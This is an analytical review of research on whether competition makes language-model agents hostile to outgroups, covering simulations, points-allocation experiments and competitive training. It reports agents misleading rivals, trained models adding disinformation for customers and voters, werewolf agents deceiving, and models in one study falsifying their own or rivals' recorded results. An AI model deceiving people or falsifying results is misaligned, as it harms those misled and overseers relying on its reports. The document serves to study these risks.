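*TerraLingua* (2026) gave its agents personality traits instead of moral types. It ran eight conditions five times each, and each run started with 20 agents and lasted up to 3,000 steps. Agents could eat, reproduce, exchange messages, leave written notes for others to find, and give energy to neighbours or take it from them. All the agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Claude models labelled the events in their logs.

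The agents readily formed coalitions. They invited each other to collaborate, divided tasks and built shared guides to finding food. On average, about 41% of the agents in a community read any given note, compared with 6% of outsiders. The comparison is partly circular, because a program drew the community boundaries around agents that often met or exchanged things.

Fighting, deception and killing were rare. One agent left a note warning of poor food to the south, and its private reasoning showed that it wanted to keep rivals out of its way. Two others got into a series of thefts in the first few steps, until one moved away.

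Group aggression was most common where food was abundant. Counts of labelled episodes in that condition, adjusted for community size, were 0.33 for aggression, 0.23 for territorial conflict and 0.37 for displays of dominance. This seems to contradict the idea that scarcity breeds conflict, though agents in the abundant world also saw 20 steps of their history instead of one. Longer memory alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because agents with longer memory and scarce food showed less group aggression. Agents in the abundant world also interacted more, much as chimpanzee communities at Kanyawara met more often when fruit was plentiful near their border.

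These figures are weak evidence for claim 3. The program that identified communities treated theft, like friendship, as a social tie, so a thief and its victim could end up in the same "community". An episode of group aggression may therefore have been a fight between members rather than a joint attack on an outsider.

Agents can also act together without a rival group. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had joined an attack on an outside platform.

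### Telling agents that outsiders are a threat

None of these simulations divided agents into arbitrary groups, but Abdurahman and colleagues did in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*. They randomly split 25 agents in a virtual town into Group A and Group B. Each agent's prompt repeatedly stated whether the agent felt that the other group threatened its safety and resources (a realistic threat) or its values and traditions (a symbolic threat). They ran each of the four combinations ten times, for three simulated days per run. The agents made their own plans, and another language model judged which of their actions were hostile to the other group.

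In the study's statistical model, a one-unit increase in a variable with coefficient b multiplies the rate of hostile actions by e^b. The table gives this change for each variable.

| Variable | Coefficient | Change in hostile actions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat | 0.33 | +39% |
| Symbolic threat | 0.16 | +17% |
| Both threats together, beyond their separate effects | −0.15 | −14% |
| Peaceful contact with the other group in the previous hour | −0.46 | −37% |

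Symbolic threat therefore added almost nothing when agents already faced a realistic one. Hostility peaked early and then declined, although the prompts kept repeating the threat. Hateful talk didn't predict more hostile actions later, but bias in favour of an agent's own group did. In 160 further runs, living in separate neighbourhoods reduced hostility overall, but hardly at all among members of a large majority group.

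The random assignment makes this good evidence that statements about a threat caused hostility. It doesn't show that scarcity did, because the town had no shortage and the other group posed no actual danger. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of threat, because agents in the other condition were told that they didn't feel threatened, rather than having threat left out of their prompts. This may have made them unusually friendly.

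The results also depend on the choice of model. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to act with hostility or suppressed it completely, so the researchers chose Mistral Small, which has weaker restrictions. That was reasonable for a study of human conflict, but the results show how a permissive model behaves when it is told emphatically in its prompt that outsiders are dangerous. They don't show whether competition would lead an agent to believe that.

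### Taking points from outsiders

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* gave agents a choice that could directly harm outsiders. Sixty-four agents running on GPT-4o-mini were split into two arbitrary groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 treated them equally, and lower columns favoured the first recipient. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group. The researchers used three tables, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

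| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Average column, insider and outsider | Average column, two insiders | Average column when the other group is human, insider and outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.73 |
| About 1 point | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.95 |

The agents clearly favoured insiders, and did so more strongly when favouring them took less from outsiders. Their bias also grew over repeated trials. It disappeared when the prompt said that everyone in the other group was human, and came back when the agents doubted that the humans were real. The researchers think the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when the models believe they are dealing with people.

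Some of these choices did real damage. In the table with the largest losses, column 1 gives the insider 12 points and takes 21 from the outsider. But even choosing column 1 isn't evidence of hate. Below column 6, each step toward column 1 gives the insider 2 points and takes 4 from the outsider. With the first section's weights, an agent takes those steps if 2α > 4γ, or γ < α/2. So an agent would go all the way to column 1 even if it valued an outsider's points 40% as much as an insider's.

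The agents may also have recognised the task, since it closely follows a famous psychology experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) examines this possibility in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model's favouritism score was about 0.22 to 0.25 in the standard version of the experiment and 0.13 to 0.15 in an altered one. Recall may therefore account for some of the favouritism, though probably not all of it. The model also refused to answer 23.8% of the time in one condition, but at most 2.5% when it had a personality to play. Averages that leave out refusals may overstate a model's tendency to discriminate.

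### Copying the group

The agents that took points from outsiders could not keep any for themselves, so favouring insiders lost them nothing. Chen found that a group label matters much less once agents can keep the points, as the first section described for one model. The label effect shrank in all twelve OpenAI models where it had been large, and its median fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2. In the version where agents could not keep points, deleting the sentence that told them they would receive nothing either way also cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter.

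With points at stake, shared history affected the agents more than the label did. After ten rounds in which groups had tended to favour their own members, history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of 15 OpenAI models. This favouritism extended to strangers with the same label, as claim 4 predicts for the treatment of insiders and outsiders.

Chen then replaced the real history with invented histories to find out what the agents were responding to. Positive numbers in the table mean that an agent gave more to its own group, and negative numbers mean that it gave more to the other group.

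| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split equally | The agent's group had favoured the other group | Groups had favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

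All 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group if their own group had done so. This is strong evidence against a fixed preference for insiders and against simple recall, because an agent repeating the famous experiment's result would favour its own group. The agents seem to copy what they have seen their group do. When a person's record conflicted with the group's, the 11 stronger models followed the person's record, while the four smallest followed the group's.

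In societies with a real history, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, so there was no biased norm for it to copy. When given an invented history of favouritism, it discriminated like the other models. A society of agents might therefore stay fair because its members began fairly, even if many of them would have followed a biased majority. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards insiders.

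Agents' former group membership had little effect on how they treated strangers. When Chen's agents moved to a new group and divided points between two agents they had never met, 14 of the 15 models favoured the one with the new group's label. However, some models kept rewarding old partners who had treated them well. The swap test in the first section is meant to show whether membership matters beyond current incentives, and here the agents mostly kept ties to individuals they knew.

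The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1-mini, but the effect remained in the nine stronger models under every wording. A more basic limit is that the experiment measures favouritism rather than hostility, because agents could withhold points but couldn't destroy anyone's.

Chen also tested whether agents would favour their own group more after outsiders attacked it. The agents were given an invented history in which the other group excluded their group, blamed it and took its points for five rounds. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1, with no general change across the models. Mistreatment by particular insiders had a much more consistent effect. When agents later divided points between one of those insiders and an uninvolved outsider, 14 of the 15 models gave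 the insider almost nothing.

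## Does training to win leave a lasting hostile disposition?

Chen's language models copied their groups' habits from a record in the prompt, but the models themselves didn't change. Claim 5, that aggression outlasts the competition that produced it, concerns a more lasting change. A model trained to beat rivals might later treat the people and programs it meets in ordinary work as rivals too.

An agent can show hostility during or after a contest for three reasons:

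- Hostility pays in the current game. An agent that responds to incentives will then stop when the game ends.
- A record of the contest is still in the prompt, and the model carries on in the same spirit. Clearing the record removes the effect.
- Training has changed the network, so the hostility also appears in new tasks, with no record of the contest.

Only a change in the network that shows up elsewhere is a disposition in the first section's sense.

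### A transfer test

A transfer test trains a model in one setting and measures its behaviour in another. To test claim 5, experimenters could train one copy of a model on competitive games and give a second copy the same amount of training on tasks without a rival, such as solo puzzles. They would then compare how the two copies treat a stranger in a new conversation where there is nothing to win.

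The best measure of a lasting hostile disposition is whether an agent gives up reward to harm others when it gains nothing from the harm. Economists measure this in people with the Money Burning Game. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes a version in which people received 40 tokens worth £0.40 and could spend them to reduce other people's bonuses. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) lets a language model give up 6 points to remove 30 from its partner. But the partner has just failed to share, so a model that does this may be punishing it. A transfer test should therefore use a stranger who has done nothing wrong. Under the first section's utility function, an agent gives up 1 point to destroy 5 of an outsider's points only if γ, the weight it gives to outsiders, is below −1/5.

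The table shows where hostility should appear under each explanation.

| Source of the hostility | During the contest | Peaceful task, record of the contest in the prompt | Peaceful task, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives in the game | Yes | No | No |
| Record in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changed network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other kinds of training can also make a model less safe, so the copy trained without a rival is essential for telling whether competition caused a change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), three models' refusal rates on a safety test fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% after 500 steps of self-training. This training was meant to improve the models' abilities, not to beat a rival.

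Experimenters could test claim 4 at the same time by giving all the competitive copy's opponents the same team label, then checking whether the copy harms strangers with that label more than strangers without it.

### Models that compete for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Training worked like this:

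1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story, with some reasoning before each.
2. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both messages and chose one.
3. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the more popular message and the reasoning behind it.
4. In the second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments, which could show it what had worked in each message.

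Both methods made the models slightly more successful. With simulated audiences, the trained models won between 53% and 55% of comparisons with their untrained versions, averaged over the two models and depending on the task and method. Text feedback did a little better on average. Real people also favored the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each kind before training and after text feedback.

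| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about products | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Rejection fine-tuning changed all ten in the same direction. But some of the relative increases are small in absolute terms. With rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that contained a misleading claim rose by 57%, from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15.

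The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. Counting both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 cases with the biography audience but in only 13 of 20 with the demographic one. Misleading product claims and populist rhetoric increased in every case with both audiences, so the evidence for those two is the strongest.

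Most of this harm fell on the audience, not rivals. One trained model told customers that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78. The models couldn't sabotage the competing message and didn't see it when they wrote their own. Misleading customers harmed others for gain, but it is closer to neglect of outsiders than to hatred of competitors.

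Populist rhetoric comes closest to intergroup hostility. Before training, one campaign statement praised the candidate as a defender of the Constitution. After training, the statement accused the "radical progressive left" of attacking it. The model was competing against another statement for the same candidate, not against the left, and it seems to have learned that naming an enemy wins votes. This supports claim 2, that agents discover when aggression is rewarded. Here, the simulated voters provided the reward.

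Training changed these models, and the harmful content appeared in messages about new products, candidates and stories. But the models were still doing the task they had trained for, where such content presumably helped them win. El and Zou didn't test whether a model trained to sell headphones would also lie to a colleague or harm a stranger. They also had no comparison group that trained for as long without competing.

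### More antisocial answers after a game

Models can also become more antisocial without any training. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had four models play three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Each game lasted five rounds, and in each round the players chatted before choosing whether to cooperate. Before and after the game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, including agreeableness, psychopathy and belief that the ends justify the means.

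In some games, all three players had the same ordinary instructions, which described them as competitive game players. In others, one player was told to value cooperation and another, the malicious player, was told to win by any means, including lying. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the psychopathy scores of players with the ordinary instructions. Chang and colleagues tried both remedies in the games with a malicious player.

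| Model | All players ordinary | One benevolent and one malicious opponent | Same opponents, instructions repeated | Same opponents, instructions and trait reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +9 | +16 | +30 | −8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +17 | +35 | +46 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1 | +1 | +11 | −13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Competition made DeepSeek and Llama clearly more antisocial, and the effect was larger with a malicious opponent. Qwen and gpt-oss mostly didn't become more antisocial. Qwen's scores on three of the four antisocial traits fell when all players had the ordinary instructions, and gpt-oss became more willing to cooperate with other AI systems.

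Repeating the instructions made things worse. Chang and colleagues think this is because the instructions leave out the model's default cooperative traits. A simpler explanation is that the instructions described the model as competitive, so repeating them reinforced the competition.

Their own remedy is to remind the model of traits it scored highly on before the game, for example by stating that treating people with kindness and respect is important. Adding these reminders worked better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. But Llama's score for believing that the ends justify the means still rose by 20 points, compared with 31 without any remedy.

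The remedy may also be less effective than it appears, because the reminders came from the same collection of questionnaires that measured the traits. A model that has just been reminded that it values kindness may repeat this in its answers without behaving any more kindly. A better test would measure the model's behavior in a new game, such as whether it gives up its own points to destroy a stranger's.

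These changes in score can't be a lasting disposition of the network, because the network never changed. The game's transcript was still in the prompt when the models answered, and a new conversation without it would start from the original scores. All the conversations were games, so it is also unclear how much of the change came from competition and how much from a long conversation of any kind. The effect could still matter for an agent that keeps a long memory of its dealings with others.

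### Debating under threat of removal

In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four models debated questions over several rounds. In the competitive version, the prompt said that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model scored the debaters for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, which together made up an "over-competition" score. Some debates also added a model as a fair judge, which commented on the quality of each answer.

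| Task | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat of removal and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat raised the score most on tasks with no correct answer. It also lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 24% to 20%, and the factuality score for persuasive essays from 0.50 to 0.26. The fair judge reduced over-competition on every task, but accuracy on the factual questions dropped further, to 10%.

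Boasting was the most common of these behaviours, followed by inflammatory language and then personal attacks. A higher score is therefore only partly evidence of hostility, since a debater can boast without harming anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted the most, while Claude Opus 4 used the most inflammatory language. In debates among ten models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, ChatGPT-4o and Kimi K2 were relatively restrained. General ability was only weakly related to over-competition.

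After each debate, Ma and colleagues showed the four models the full record and asked what they thought of the others. They told each model once that it had won and once that it had lost. When told they had won, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 praised their opponents about 95% of the time. Gemini criticised its opponents in 60% of cases when told it had won, but praised them in 97% when told it had lost. For most of these models, the hostile tone seems to have faded once the contest was over, even with the whole debate still in the prompt. However, a model gives up nothing by praising its opponents, so the praise is weak evidence of goodwill.

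This result differs from the one for DeepSeek and Llama, whose answers stayed more antisocial after their games. The two experiments used different models and questions, so they don't show how often a record of competition affects later behaviour.

Information about a contest can also prompt sabotage. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) told three models in training that only the most accurate would advance, and the models sometimes wrote code that falsified their own recorded results or a rival's. They did this in response to the prompt's description of the contest, rather than because sabotage had helped them win earlier contests.

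### What else competitive training teaches

Training against a rival can have effects beyond the game. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models learned by self-play on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks had risen from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no benchmark problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had more training beforehand, gained only 2 points.

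Liu and colleagues also traced particular habits from the games to mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematical solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This suggests that a habit carries over more when it is useful in the new task. Hostility doesn't help solve mathematics problems, so good benchmark scores don't show whether the model would be hostile to another agent. Liu and colleagues measured reasoning and success in games, but not hostility or cooperation.

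Yuan, Xu and colleagues (*MARSHAL*, 2025) came closer to a transfer test. They trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses alone and found that it also improved at Mini Hanabi, a card game in which both players share a score. The model could evidently still cooperate after competitive training. But in Hanabi, harming a partner lowers one's own score, so even a mildly hostile agent has good reason to help. A game in which the model had to choose between helping a partner and beating it would have been a harder test.

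Yuan and colleagues also tested their models in multi-agent systems that solve mathematics and general knowledge problems. Models trained on competitive games did best in a system where agents debate, while the one trained on Hanabi did best in a system where agents cooperate. The kind of game may therefore have a lasting effect on how a model works with others, but these tests measured only whether the answers were correct.

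Competition can even teach models to compromise if the reward allows it. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on conversations between characters with conflicting goals, such as a buyer and a seller. The trained model showed more empathy and sought compromise more often, although neither was part of its reward. However, the reward included points for good relationships and following social rules, so the model was not trained only to win.

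The same researchers also used Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. The reward depended on which side won and was reduced for players eliminated early. Training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Among trained werewolves, 59% of those who survived had hidden their identity effectively, compared with 35% of those eliminated. Survivors also manipulated votes more (43% compared with 26%) and supported their teammates more (41% compared with 32%).

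These figures compare werewolves that survived with those that were eliminated, not the model before and after training. They show that deception and teamwork were associated with survival, but not how much training increased them. Still, the model learned to compromise in the setting where good relationships earned points, whereas deception helped it survive in the one where only winning mattered. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the werewolf model became more deceptive in ordinary conversations.

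No published study appears to have measured spite or hostility to an out-group before and after competitive training and then checked whether it persisted in an unrelated task. The self-play studies report no hostility, but without such tests this is weak evidence that there was none. Meanwhile, researchers are extending this kind of training. *GameSmith* (2026), for example, is about scaling up zero-sum self-play with synthesised games.

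### Why rivalry might spread to other tasks

An agent can't learn the difference between doing well and beating the other player from two-player zero-sum games. Let x be the agent's score and y the other player's. Because y is always −x, the agent's lead is x − y = 2x. An agent that maximises its own score and one that maximises its lead therefore make the same choices and receive the same rewards throughout training.

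Outside the game, these rules can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent can either give both players 5 points or take 4 for itself and leave the other with none. An agent that maximises its own score takes the 5, while one that maximises its lead takes the 4, because it then leads by 4 points instead of 0. It gives up 1 point to deprive the other player of 5, which is the kind of harm the transfer test is meant to detect. Its γ, as defined in the first section, is −1, although nobody rewarded it for hurting anyone outside a contest.

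Training on a mixture of games can distinguish the two rules. When players share a score, as in Hanabi, the lead is always zero, so an agent that cares only about its lead has no reason to play well. Yuan and colleagues found improvement at Hanabi, which is some evidence against a pure rule of beating the other player, though a weaker preference for winning could easily have gone unnoticed.

Narrow training can also have unexpectedly broad effects. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in other areas. A model rewarded for misleading customers might therefore plausibly mislead other people too. The finding gives less reason to worry about training a model to win at noughts and crosses, since a legal winning move isn't an example of bad behaviour.

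Different games may also rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing one pattern in a model's internal activity altered its choices in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. If competitive training changed such a pattern, it could affect the model's behavior in games it had never trained on. But strengthening this pattern made the model cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma and less in Stag Hunt, and gave no control over its choices in a third game, so the pattern clearly does not control hostility in general.

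### Why it might not

A model can also learn to check what kind of situation it is in. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models against 240 standard strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When an opponent changed its strategy, the models detected the change within a few rounds and adjusted their own. A model that adapts this quickly need not carry hostility from one opponent to the next. The theory of how traits spread in training predicts that varied training should encourage this kind of checking.

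Self-play also works against lasting hostility towards a group, because an opponent that runs the same network has no stable identity for the model to become hostile to. Self-play could still teach a model to beat whichever opponent it faces, but such general competitiveness would not support claim 4.

Being good at competing doesn't seem to make a model uncooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. The models played competitive games in similar ways, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. If competitive skill came with hostility, models with similar skill should have cooperated at more similar rates.

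Affonso attributes the differences to how developers train their models, which would mean training can leave lasting tendencies towards cooperation or defection. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of competitive training, and some of the tendencies depended on the situation. The newest Google models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected once the other player could no longer punish them. A test of claim 5 should therefore include strangers who can't retaliate, since a model that behaves well only under threat of punishment would otherwise pass.
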